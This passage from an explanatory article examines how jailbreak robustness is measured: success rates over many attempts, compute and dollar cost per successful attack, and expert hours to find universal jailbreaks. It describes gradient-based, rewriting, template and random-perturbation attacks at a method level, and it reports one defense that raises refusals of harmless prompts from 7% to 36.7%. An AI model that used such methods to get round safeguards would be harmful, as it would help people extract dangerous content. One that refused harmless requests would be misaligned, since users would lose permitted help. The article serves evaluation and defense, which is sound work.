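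They fitted a variant that allows some requests to be unbreakable. For three models, it estimated success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% within 100 attempts, while the observed rates in the same data were 67%, 22% and 15%. They decided not to use it for larger numbers of attempts. SABER's fitting method, which is more complex than theirs, might have done better, but checking a fitted curve against the data it came from takes almost no effort and should be routine.

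Unbreakable requests also affect ASR@N at large N. Under a plain Beta distribution, every request is eventually broken, and ASR@N approaches 100%. If some requests are truly unbreakable, ASR@N levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues give a formula for this case, but a small test can't easily distinguish an unbreakable request from a very hard one. Even 10,000 failed attempts on a request only show, with 95% confidence, that its success probability per attempt is below about 0.03%.

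### Rankings that reverse

Success rates grow at different speeds for different attacks, so their curves can cross. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One uses a language model trained to write attack texts, and the other makes random changes to the request, as in Best-of-N. The trained attack succeeded more often on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the 15th.

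The same data suggest that the ranking of models can also reverse. These results use one of the two judges. The single-attempt rates come from the fitted distributions, and the rates for 1,000 attempts are measurements.

| Attack | Model | α | β | 1 attempt | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained attack | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.2% |
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 92.6% |
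| Random changes | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 97.6% |

The order at 1,000 attempts is the reverse of the order at one. Under random changes, Llama looks about three times as safe as GPT-4.1-mini on the first attempt but ends up with fewer unbroken requests. Some requests break GPT-4.1-mini within a few attempts and others take many, while the number needed varies less for Llama. With the other judge, the two models finish almost level, at 88.6% for GPT-4.1-mini and 88.0% for Llama. The reversal between models is therefore less certain than the one between attacks, but Llama's large first-attempt advantage disappears under both judges.

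Which of two models looks safer can therefore depend on the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Comparing them at unequal numbers of attempts is even less reliable.

### Does the curve bend?

If the exponent is fixed, every tenfold increase in attempts breaks the same fraction of the remaining requests. Two papers from 2026 dispute this for different reasons.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled many replies to harmful requests, with and without added attack text. Without the added text, the unbroken share fell roughly as a power law. With it, weaker models failed much faster, and the researchers describe the curve with an additional factor:

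unbroken share ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN)

μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, μ is zero and the power law remains. If the attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. If that minimum is 1% per attempt, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts makes the unbroken share about 8,500 times smaller than the power law alone would.

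Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B bent clearly away from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed approximately straight. If this finding is right, a power law fitted to a small test could greatly overestimate how many attempts a weak model will withstand under a strong attack.

Biroli (2026) argues in *Escaping Alignment* that such a bend can come from the size of the test set. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly all the others, the average follows the curve for that one request, which is exponential. The bend therefore appears in every finite test that runs long enough, whatever is true of harmful requests in general.

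Biroli's own data fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-3B received 10,000 altered versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests, and the curve bent after roughly 100 attempts, about the number needed to get the model to comply with the hardest request. When Biroli recomputed the curve for smaller random subsets of the requests, it bent earlier.

Adding requests should help to separate the two explanations. As the test set grows, the bend should move to larger numbers of attempts if it comes from the size of the set, but stay where it is if the attack really leaves no request safe. Biroli's subsets are a test of this kind, but the attempts used random noise rather than the attack texts that Halder and colleagues added. Biroli also notes that the model does not apply to attacks that search for a text step by step. So the finite test set explains the bend in Biroli's data, but may or may not explain the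 one that Halder and colleagues found.

The judge's mistakes are a third possible cause of the bend at 100 attempts. Biroli used two judge models, a lenient one that flagged 4.4% of replies as harmful and a stricter one that flagged 0.3%. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli read 97 replies that only the lenient judge had flagged, and two were harmful. The lenient judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the replies to these requests, which gives a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. Its mistakes therefore largely caused the bend. With the stricter judge, no such bend appeared within 10,000 attempts.

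If the judge raises false alarms at a steady rate, every request has a minimum chance of "success", which is the condition for an exponential factor. Adding more requests would not move a bend caused by these false alarms, so the test above works only with a very accurate judge. Halder and colleagues used Mistral-7B as a judge, and its errors could have affected their curves too.

### A barrier with five parameters

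Biroli also rejects the fixed exponent and proposes a different model, borrowed from the physics of glass. In this picture, a harmful reply has to get over a barrier, and its probability falls exponentially with the barrier's height:

chance of a harmful reply = e^−(F + V/T)

F is the request's fixed barrier, V is an additional barrier that varies between altered versions of the request, and T is the temperature. At temperature 1, for a request with F = 2, a version with V = 1 succeeds 5% of the time (e^−3) and one with V = 3 succeeds 0.7% of the time (e^−5).

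Within a request, V follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. Some requests are more susceptible to alterations than others, which means that their values of V tend to be smaller. Five parameters describe the whole set of requests:

- the average of F, or baseline safety
- the spread of F between requests
- the average susceptibility to alterations, on a logarithmic scale
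- the spread of that susceptibility
- the correlation between F and susceptibility

The network's hidden state provides some evidence for V. Across different versions of the same request, a linear function of the hidden state at the end of the prompt explained about 70% of the variation in success (on a logarithmic scale) in two Qwen models, but only 19% in Gemma-2-9B. Tests at four new temperatures also supported the assumption that temperature affects only V. Predictions based on it were 3.7 to 7.5 times as accurate as predictions that assumed temperature affects both barriers.

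If each version gets only one reply, the five parameters reduce to two. Each request has an effective barrier E, defined so that the request's average success probability is e^(−E). E approximately follows a normal distribution across requests, so the two parameters are its average and spread.

The model with normally distributed barriers seems close to the Beta model, but it differs for the hardest requests because extremely small success probabilities are rarer than in a Beta distribution. As attempts accumulate, fewer and fewer very hard requests remain to slow the average down, so the exponent keeps rising.

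Biroli measured this drift in Qwen2.5-7B. With the lenient judge, the exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. A tenfold increase in attempts would leave 47% of the unbroken requests still unbroken at an exponent of 0.33, and 13% at 0.89. With the stricter judge, the exponent was lower but rose just as steadily, from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request dominated the average over this range, so the finite-test effect doesn't explain the drift.

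A rising exponent would also help explain why the earlier forecasts tended to be too low, because a curve fitted to the first 100 or 1,000 attempts misses the later acceleration.

### From 100 versions to 10,000

Biroli tested the forecasts on two Qwen models, adding random noise to the embeddings to create the altered versions. Biroli fitted the forecasts to 100 versions of each of 400 requests, then used a separate run with 10,000 versions to measure how many requests remained unbroken. The table gives the typical factor by which each forecast of the unbroken share was wrong beyond 100 attempts. A perfect forecast would have a factor of 1.

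| Model | Judge | Barrier model | Beta distribution | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Lenient | 1.22 | 1.64 | about 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Strict | 1.04 | 1.55 | 2.62 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lenient | 1.23 | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Strict | 1.07 | 1.72 | 1.61 |

The barrier model was the most accurate in every row, but in the first row the difference has little practical meaning. There, the barrier model and the Beta distribution were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, by which point less than 0.1% of the 400 requests remained, or less than half a request. The advantage is more convincing for the 7B model, where the forecasts diverged sooner.

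The forecast also used more replies than "from 100 to 10,000" suggests. Biroli sampled 300 replies to each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, while the run being forecast took only 10,000. The experiment is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not show that five parameters can be estimated from a small number of replies. SABER's main test used 100 replies per request.

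### Barriers that depend on the noise

A model's average barrier does not by itself establish its safety margin. Biroli's fitted averages for the chat versions of four models are 2.75 for Llama-3.1-8B, 3.03 for Gemma-2-9B, 3.07 for Qwen2.5-3B and 4.40 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the model with the highest average is not necessarily the safest.

These numbers come from different amounts of noise. Embeddings are on a different scale in each model, so Biroli adjusted the noise for each one until the typical request succeeded in 1–5% of attempts. The noise setting was 0.015 for Llama and 0.080 for Gemma. A success rate of 5% corresponds to a barrier of 3.0 and 1% to a barrier of 4.6, so the adjustment alone would put the average barriers in roughly the observed range.

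A model's barrier depends on the noise setting and the judge. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average barrier fell from 6.8 to 3.4 when the noise setting rose from 0.024 to 0.038. On identical replies at the main noise setting, the average was 3.07 with the lenient judge and 6.53 with the strict one, corresponding to typical success rates of 4.6% and 0.15%.

Two versions of the same model at the same noise setting give a more meaningful comparison. The average barrier of Qwen2.5-7B was 0.72 before it was trained to follow instructions and refuse, and 4.40 afterwards. These barriers correspond to success rates of about 49% and 1.2% per attempt.

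Biroli recommends comparing models at similar typical success rates instead of at the same noise setting. The average barriers then differ little, so the spread is more informative. Llama and Gemma have similar averages, but Llama's barriers vary much more (a standard deviation of 1.89 compared with 0.69). With a wider spread, more requests succeed within a few attempts and more continue to fail after many. A model's spread can also change with the noise setting. In Qwen2.5-3B, it fell from 1.60 to about 0.5 as the noise setting doubled from 0.024 to 0.048.

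### One query budget per model?

A natural summary is a query budget, the number of attempts an attacker needs. Feng and colleagues propose reporting the number needed to break a chosen share of requests. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted how many attempts would break 95% of requests in three cases. They predicted 466, 382 and 197, and the actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223. These predictions are accurate enough to be useful, at least when the target is not far beyond the attempts already made.

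The number of attempts needed can depend heavily on the chosen share of requests. In the two example distributions, which both start at 10%, breaking half of the requests takes 9 attempts with Beta(1, 9) and about 530 with Beta(0.1, 0.9). Breaking 90% takes 81 attempts with the first and about five billion with the second. No one could check the last figure, which depends entirely on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero. The real number would be far smaller if the exponent drifts upward, as Biroli found, and might not exist if some requests are unbreakable.

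A query budget also depends on the attack. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues needed 6,000 attempts to reach a 74% success rate with random changes alone, but only 274 when they combined these with another known jailbreak. Quoting the first number as the model's query budget would therefore overstate it 22-fold. The budget depends on the judge, the temperature and the list of requests too, and it may not hold for new requests.

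The formulas assume that attempts at the same request are independent and equally likely to succeed. Repeated replies to one altered version of the request don't meet this condition, because they all share the same barrier V. Suppose one version in ten gets the model to comply half the time and the other nine never work, so that a random attempt succeeds 5% of the time. Twenty attempts then have a 64% chance of at least one success if each uses a different version, but only a 10% chance if they all use the same randomly chosen version.

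Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own experiment. One of their attacks always produced the same text, and the model ran at temperature 0, so the 100 attempts they had recorded were one attempt repeated. They could not have spotted the problem by reading individual replies. They raised the temperature and reran all the tests, and they now recommend counting the distinct replies.

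Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from each failure. Later attempts may then be more likely to succeed, so a budget that assumes independence could be much too high.

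## The computing cost of a successful attack

Counting attempts does not measure how much computation each one takes. An attacker may send a ready-made text or first use a great deal of computation to produce one.

Security analysts who estimate a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it, assume that the adversary knows how the system works. They ask whether a break is feasible on a realistic budget, not only whether it is possible. Ehghaghi and colleagues apply this idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. They use a standard approximation for the cost of passing text through a model:

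FLOPs ≈ 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

Generating a 250-token reply with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs. One of the attacks tested is gradient-based: it uses the model's own weights to work out which changes to a text would help. Each step takes 128 trial passes through the model, plus a gradient calculation counted as three more passes. With texts of about 100 tokens, a step takes about 210 TFLOPs before the model writes any reply. A query count would record the 4-TFLOP reply and the 210-TFLOP step as one step each.

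### From steps to a curve

For each limit on the number of steps, Ehghaghi and colleagues compute the risk, which is the share of trials that succeed within the limit, and the average compute used per request. A request uses no more compute after its first success. Plotting risk against compute gives a risk–compute curve.

Suppose each step of an attack takes 10 TFLOPs, and an attacker tries four requests. The attack succeeds at step 1 for the first request, step 2 for the second and step 4 for the third, but it never succeeds for the fourth.

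| Steps allowed | Risk | Average TFLOPs per request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 17.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 22.5 |
| 4 | 75% | 27.5 |

The compute to 50% risk is the average compute used per request at the first limit where the attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. In the example, it is 17.5 TFLOPs. This average includes requests on which the attack never succeeds, so it differs from the compute per success. The attacker in the example used 70 TFLOPs in total for two successes, or 35 TFLOPs per success. If the risk never reaches 50%, the measure is infinite.

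A second measure, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total compute. This formula gives the average height of the curve, a unitless number between 0 and 1. But the paper reports its results in risk per TFLOP, so the actual calculation must divide by compute again. Either way, a high value means that an attack reaches high risk with little compute.

### Ten models and three attacks

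The experiment covered ten open models: four versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, three sizes of Qwen2.5 and three Qwen3 models. Besides the gradient-based attack, Ehghaghi and colleagues used a rewriting attack, in which a second language model rephrases the request after each refusal, and a template attack, which inserts the request into a template chosen from a fixed set. They ran each attack with ten random seeds and at most ten steps on 200 HarmBench requests and the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

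These are the HarmBench results for nine of the models. Each cell shows the compute needed to reach 50% risk, in TFLOPs, and, in brackets, the attack success rate within ten steps.

| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu 3, supervised fine-tuning | never (31%) | never (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
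| Tulu 3, final | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The Tulu rows follow one model through its training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the base model to imitate example answers, preference training teaches it to favor better replies over worse ones, and a final stage rewards it for answers that pass a program's check. Tulu was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning and became easier after each later stage. A developer who releases the last version may therefore not be releasing the most robust one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect the later stages included too few attacks and gave too little weight to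 refusals, but they did not test this explanation.

The success rates alone put the four versions in the same order, so measuring compute is mainly useful for comparing attacks. Against the final version, the gradient-based attack needs about 20 times as much computation as the template attack to reach 50% risk, so an attacker with limited compute would choose the templates.

Extra safety training made one model harder to break with two attacks but easier with a third. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. This training raised the compute needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs under the rewriting attack, and raised it slightly under the template attack. But the gradient-based attack, which never reached 50% on the original model, reached it on the SafeRL version at 189.0 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety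 training used attacks in natural language, whereas gradient-based attacks produce odd strings that look nothing like them. Even under the rewriting attack, the original model held up better at small compute budgets and the SafeRL version did better only at larger ones.

The compute an attack needs also depends on the kind of harm the attacker wants. For the SafeRL model under the template attack, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold across HarmBench categories, with cybercrime needing the least and harassment the most. On JailbreakBench, which uses different categories, it varied about threefold. The attack was less efficient overall against SafeRL than against the original model, but more efficient for cybercrime and other illegal activities. An average over categories would greatly overstate the compute needed by someone who only wants help with hacking.

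Models ranked almost identically on the two sets of requests, with rank correlations of at least 0.96 for every measure and attack. This is good evidence that the measures don't depend on the particular requests, although some JailbreakBench requests come from HarmBench. The correlations don't show whether the rankings would hold for new attacks, and the two Qwen3-4B models show that the compute needed for one attack can be a poor predictor of the compute needed for another.

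In the table, "never" means only "not within ten steps", and ten steps is very few for a gradient-based attack. Menon and Cheng (2026) allowed 250 steps in *Beyond Attack Success Rate: Cost-Aware Metric for Evaluating Iterative LLM Jailbreaks*.

### Harder to break, or just bigger?

The compute the gradient-based attack needed to reach 50% risk rose about twentyfold from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B, from 20.0 to 399.7 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are genuinely more resistant to this attack. But by their formula, a pass through a 7B model takes about 14 times as much compute as a pass through a 0.5B model. If passes through the target accounted for all the compute, the attack on the larger model would need only about 1.4 times as many passes (20 ÷ 14), and most of the twentyfold rise would come from the extra compute each pass takes in a larger model.

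It is hard to work out exactly how much of the rise comes from model size and how much from resistance, because the totals also include the judge, a model with 8 billion parameters that checks every reply. The judge uses the same compute whichever model is under attack, so a step on the 7B model takes less than 14 times the compute of a step on the 0.5B model, and resistance accounts for more of the rise. How much more is unclear because the published figures are inconsistent. With the stated input of about 2,000 tokens, one call to the judge would take 32 TFLOPs, but the smallest total in the table is 8.2. The 7B model seems harder to break, but by far less than a factor of 20. The success rate within ten steps, which doesn't depend on these compute figures, fell from 99% on the 0.5B model to 73% on the 7B model.

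The same accounting affects the contrast with the template attack, where the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold between the two sizes. The target model writes a single reply per step in that attack, so the judge probably accounts for much of the total, and adding this fixed amount makes the difference between models look smaller. Real attackers could skip the judge and read the replies themselves. It is still fair to conclude that size gave little protection against templates, because they succeeded 94% of the time even on the 7B model.

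An attacker who has to run an open model needs more compute if the model is larger, but this isn't evidence of a wider safety margin. A fairer comparison between sizes would divide the attacker's compute by the compute needed for one pass through the target, or compare it with the compute the defender used. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) takes the second approach. In its experiments, larger models were not reliably more robust without specific safety training. Doubling both the attacker's and the defender's compute favored the attacker, though less so for larger models.

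### What a real attacker pays

FLOPs don't depend on hardware or software, and they put very different attacks on one scale, which other researchers had used before. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) compared five attacks by success rate and total FLOPs. A random search over tokens did best on both, and attacks that search for tokens generally outperformed those that use a language model to write the text. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) found that prompt-based attacks use compute more efficiently than optimization-based ones, which agrees with the result from Ehghaghi and colleagues. The disagreement with the 2024 paper suggests that the type of attack that needs the least compute depends on the models and on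 how well each attack is implemented.

The measured compute for a rewriting attack depends on the helper model as well as the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used a 7B model to rewrite requests. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, which covers more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, reports that more capable models are better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A stronger helper uses more compute per call but may need far fewer calls.

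All these attacks need little computation in absolute terms. Ehghaghi and colleagues' gradient-based runs took 3–10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. If the processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs five cents or less. Attackers can also avoid most of the computation by reusing a text someone else found, or by searching on a small model and sending the result to a larger one. Texts found on a small open model succeeded on Qwen3-8B for 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests, and further steps on the small model soon stopped helping.

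With a closed model, the developer runs the computation and the attacker pays a price per token. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated this cost in July 2026 for four commercial models. Their imagined attacker tries random combinations of known techniques in search of one that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. To save money, the attacker first screens each combination on eight requests and fully tests only those that work on at least half. The expected cost is roughly

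price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried before one works

with a correction for combinations that are near-copies of each other. Outside biology, the estimates were $102–$206 for Grok 4.5 and $307–$581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. The researchers found no such technique for either model in biology, or for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in any field. For these cases, they put the cost at more than $14,200.

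When Timm and colleagues varied the settings, the dollar amounts changed but the ranking of models did not. Without the screening step, the estimates for Grok and Gemini rose about 5- to 11-fold. The $14,200 floor is the same with and without screening, so it is probably too high for an attacker who screens. It also applies only to random search through this collection of techniques. Timm and colleagues treat the estimates as a relative comparison because they assume that the attacker already has the researchers' software. Because the formula includes the price per attempt, a developer that cut its prices would appear less secure even if its model refused the same requests.

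Money may not be the main constraint on attacking a closed model, because every call also gives the provider a chance to notice. Menon and Cheng therefore count calls to the target separately from computation done elsewhere. In their score, a failed attack gets 0 and a successful one gets

1 − 0.2 × (additional calls ÷ maximum additional calls)²

so a success that uses up the whole budget still earns 0.8. The argument for counting calls is sound, but their results don't yet show much benefit. With a rewriting attack on three models, success rates of 17%, 31% and 60% became 13.6%, 24.8% and 48%. Each score is exactly 80% of the success rate, which means that every success received the maximum penalty and the score added no information. They have also not tested how well any detection system would use the extra calls.

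Researchers disagree about whether a model counts as safe because attacking it takes a lot of computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require more computation than realistic adversaries can manage, since perfect robustness is out of reach. Boreiko and colleagues worry that a defense can slow the search for attacks without making the model more robust. They considered a filter that blocks text to which the target model assigns low probability, which would force attackers to run the model on every candidate. They preferred a simple filter based on word-pair counts, partly because it keeps the computation for attacks low enough for researchers to test the model properly. The two positions are compatible for a defender who needs immediate protection. But if an attack takes a lot of computation only because the search is slow, that amount is a weak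 measure of the model's safety margin, since it could fall sharply as soon as someone finds a faster search.

### Cost per success and the Defense Robustness Index

Cost per success combines effort and success rate in one number:

cost per success = average effort per request ÷ attack success rate

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) uses the computing cost per successful attack to evaluate defenses against attacks that unfold over a conversation. Its Defense Robustness Index divides the cost per success against the defended model by the cost per success against the same model without the defense.

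Suppose an attacker makes an average of two attempts per request against an undefended model and succeeds on 80% of requests. Each success then takes an average of 2 ÷ 0.8, or 2.5, attempts. With a defense, the attacker averages three attempts per request and succeeds on 20%, so each success takes 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15, attempts. The index is 15 ÷ 2.5, or 6.

Dividing the effort needed to break the defended model by the effort needed to break the undefended one removes the unit. This matters because Miah and colleagues measure effort in conversation turns for some attacks and in whole attempts or search iterations for others. An index of 6 means that a successful attack takes six times as much effort, whatever the unit. The ratio also removes the effect of model size when both versions are equally large. Reaching 50% risk takes 8.5 times as much compute for the final Tulu 3 as for its base version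 under the gradient-based attack, 6.5 times as much under rewriting and 2.8 times as much under templates. These ratios are easier to interpret than the twentyfold difference between two sizes of Qwen.

However, the index is a ratio, so it doesn't show what an attack cost before the defense was added. A defense that raises the cost from $1 to $10 has a higher index than one that raises it from $1,000 to $5,000. The index can therefore fairly compare two defenses on the same model under the same attack, but not two defended models that started from different levels of safety.

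Miah and colleagues tested their own defense, which trains Llama-3.1-8B to reason about where a conversation is heading before it replies. Across seven attacks, the index ranged from 3.1 to 122. The highest value is based on only two successful attacks in 120 requests, a success rate of 1.7%, down from 86.7%. With the same effort, one success would have given an index of about 244, and three would have given about 81.

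The index also depends much more on the success rate than on effort, because each attack stops after a fixed number of tries. In the same test, the fall in successes from 104 to two accounts for a factor of 52 of the change in the index, while the additional effort accounts for a factor of only about 2.3. Both numbers could have changed if the attacker had been allowed to continue. Miah and colleagues also did not design an attack against their own defense, although they acknowledge that someone who knows its format could try to manipulate the reasoning.

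The index doesn't account for over-refusal, either. One variant of the defense cut the success rate of a conversational attack from the main version's 20.8% to 0.8%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts in one test set from 7.0% to 36.7%.

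## Expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak

The effort an attack takes is easiest to measure when a program can carry out the attack by itself. Against a commercial system with several layers of protection, someone may first have to invent a new attack, and most of the effort can then be an expert's time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well a system resists misuse by how much expert time it takes to find such an attack.

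In an early round of the Institute's tests, all four models gave harmful responses in 90–100% of cases when researchers repeated the same attacks five times, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Success rates alone therefore did little to distinguish the models. Even if every model eventually fails, the time it takes to find a working attack can differ.

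### What the testers look for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the main results and draws on two years of work with more than 30 systems. In the safeguard tests, staff pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a range of harmful requests. They have found one in every system they tested.

A universal jailbreak lets its user repeatedly get accurate harmful information over many exchanges, as a complicated project would require. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on the Institute's tests, contrasts this with getting a model to say something toxic once.

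Hours are counted until the testers have a good enough jailbreak, so a stricter definition of "good enough" means more hours for the same system. The definition varies. In the Institute's main comparison, the attack had to achieve a high rate of compliance with requests the model was trained to refuse. In its other comparisons, the information also had to be nearly as accurate as that from a similarly capable model without safeguards. The Institute gives no numerical cutoff for compliance or accuracy. Timm and colleagues require success on more than 75% of the requests in a field.

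The number of hours also depends on the testers' access. The Institute tests models through an API, the interface that software developers use, sometimes before release and sometimes with different safeguards from the public version. In 2026, OpenAI gave the Institute's testers much more help with GPT-5.6. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and see in real time how the classifiers labeled their messages. Real attackers have none of this information, so they would probably need longer to find the same jailbreak.

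### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute's main comparison is between two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The first took an expert 10 minutes to break, and the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The Institute reports a success rate of 98% for the first jailbreak and 89% for the second, so reaching 98% on the second system might have taken even longer.

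This is real progress, but the two numbers measure different kinds of work. Experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a vulnerability that was already public, and the seven hours developing a new attack. The first system might also have taken hours to break before its vulnerability was published. Part of the fortyfold rise may come from fixing known vulnerabilities, and a developer can fix each one only once. It would be a mistake to expect another such rise in the next six months.

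Chance also affects these times, and the Institute gives only one per system. Suppose a search is equally likely to succeed in any minute. If testers search two equally secure systems once each, one search will take at least ten times as long as the other about 18% of the time, and at least 42 times as long about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the fortyfold difference, especially since the testers already knew the first attack. But a difference between, say, five hours and seven would be almost no evidence that one system is more secure.

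Seven hours is one working day for an expert. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer, though it didn't test this. But a novice may not have to search at all if an expert publishes the jailbreak. The time to find the first jailbreak is therefore a reasonable measure of a system's protection only until an attack becomes public.

The Institute also cautions that compliance is not the same as risk, since a compliant reply can still be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

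### Which requests, whose system

The Institute made three other comparisons. The ratios here are calculated from the times. (The Institute's chart labels all three simply as a more than tenfold difference.)

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two recent systems from different providers, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |
| Same system, other harmful requests vs. biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
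| Open-weight model vs. well-defended closed system | 20 minutes | 5 hours | 15 |

The second row is the most informative because both figures are for the same model. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes on one topic and five hours on another, so a single figure for this system would depend on the topic tested. The Institute explains that some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one category of misuse. A category with few legitimate uses may also be easier to block without annoying ordinary users.

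Coverage can be uneven even within a well-protected category. The Institute found that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. The safety margin for those requests is zero, however long it takes to find a jailbreak that works on the rest.

An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, is harder to protect. Its users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies already in circulation. The 20 minutes in the table therefore reflects what an attacker can do with the weights more than how well the model was trained.

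More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attacks. The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Davies gives the same figure and concludes that developers' investment, rather than capability, has driven the improvement. The conclusion is plausible, but R² can't establish it. The figure concerns attack success rates in a public competition to manipulate AI agents, not expert hours, and the comparison doesn't include any measure of investment. The contrast between categories is better evidence, since a model doesn't become less capable when the topic changes from biology to something else.

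The Institute points out that a model's capability can even weaken its defenses, because a strong model may understand messages that a weaker model monitoring it does not.

### Who is searching?

Expert hours are hard to compare because experts differ in skill. Timm and colleagues give an idea of how much skill can matter. They tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each of four commercial models, then 500 combinations chosen by experts. They counted a combination as universal if it passed their 75% threshold in at least one of five fields.

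| Model | Random combinations that were universal | Expert-chosen combinations that were universal |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (2%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Expertise raised the success rate about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini. These factors are as large as most of the differences in hours that the Institute measured between systems. Two laboratories whose testers differ in skill could therefore report very different times for the same system.

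However, random and expert-chosen combinations tended to succeed in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the two models that broke. This is encouraging for comparisons, because it suggests that a weaker team may find the same weak points, only more slowly. But the result covers only one collection of techniques, and an expert who invents a new one may find a weakness that the collection misses.

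Testers also get better with practice. OpenAI works with outside red-teaming organizations over many launches and notes that they don't start from scratch with each model. A team that took six hours to break one version might break the next in six hours too, despite its much stronger defenses, because of what the team learned from the first. Davies describes the same thing at the Institute, where every improvement by the defenders has led to more sophisticated attacks.

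This may be why the time needed to find a universal jailbreak has not kept rising. The Institute's testers needed six hours to develop one that worked on GPT-5.5 for cyberattack requests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in multi-step tasks. The Institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing reported at launch, often within hours.

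Comparing these times with the earlier seven hours doesn't show that progress stopped. The earlier search concerned biology, where developers have concentrated their defenses, and the testers of GPT-5.6 had privileged access. The hours measure the gap between attackers and defenders at a particular moment, so the number stays the same if both improve at the same speed.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. A simple improvement would be to have several testers search each system separately, and to include an older system every time. If they break the older system in half the time it took before, the testers have improved, and one can adjust the new system's figure accordingly. This would require keeping a copy of the older system with its original safeguards.

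### When nobody finds one

OpenAI had four private organizations test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, for jailbreaks that unlocked forbidden behavior without making the model much less capable. None found one that qualified.

Statisticians call such results censored. The testers know that finding a jailbreak would take longer than they searched, but not how much longer. Here is an invented example with five searches of similar systems:

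| Search | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Found |
| 2 | 4 | Found |
| 3 | 6 | Found |
| 4 | 10 | Stopped without success |
| 5 | 10 | Stopped without success |

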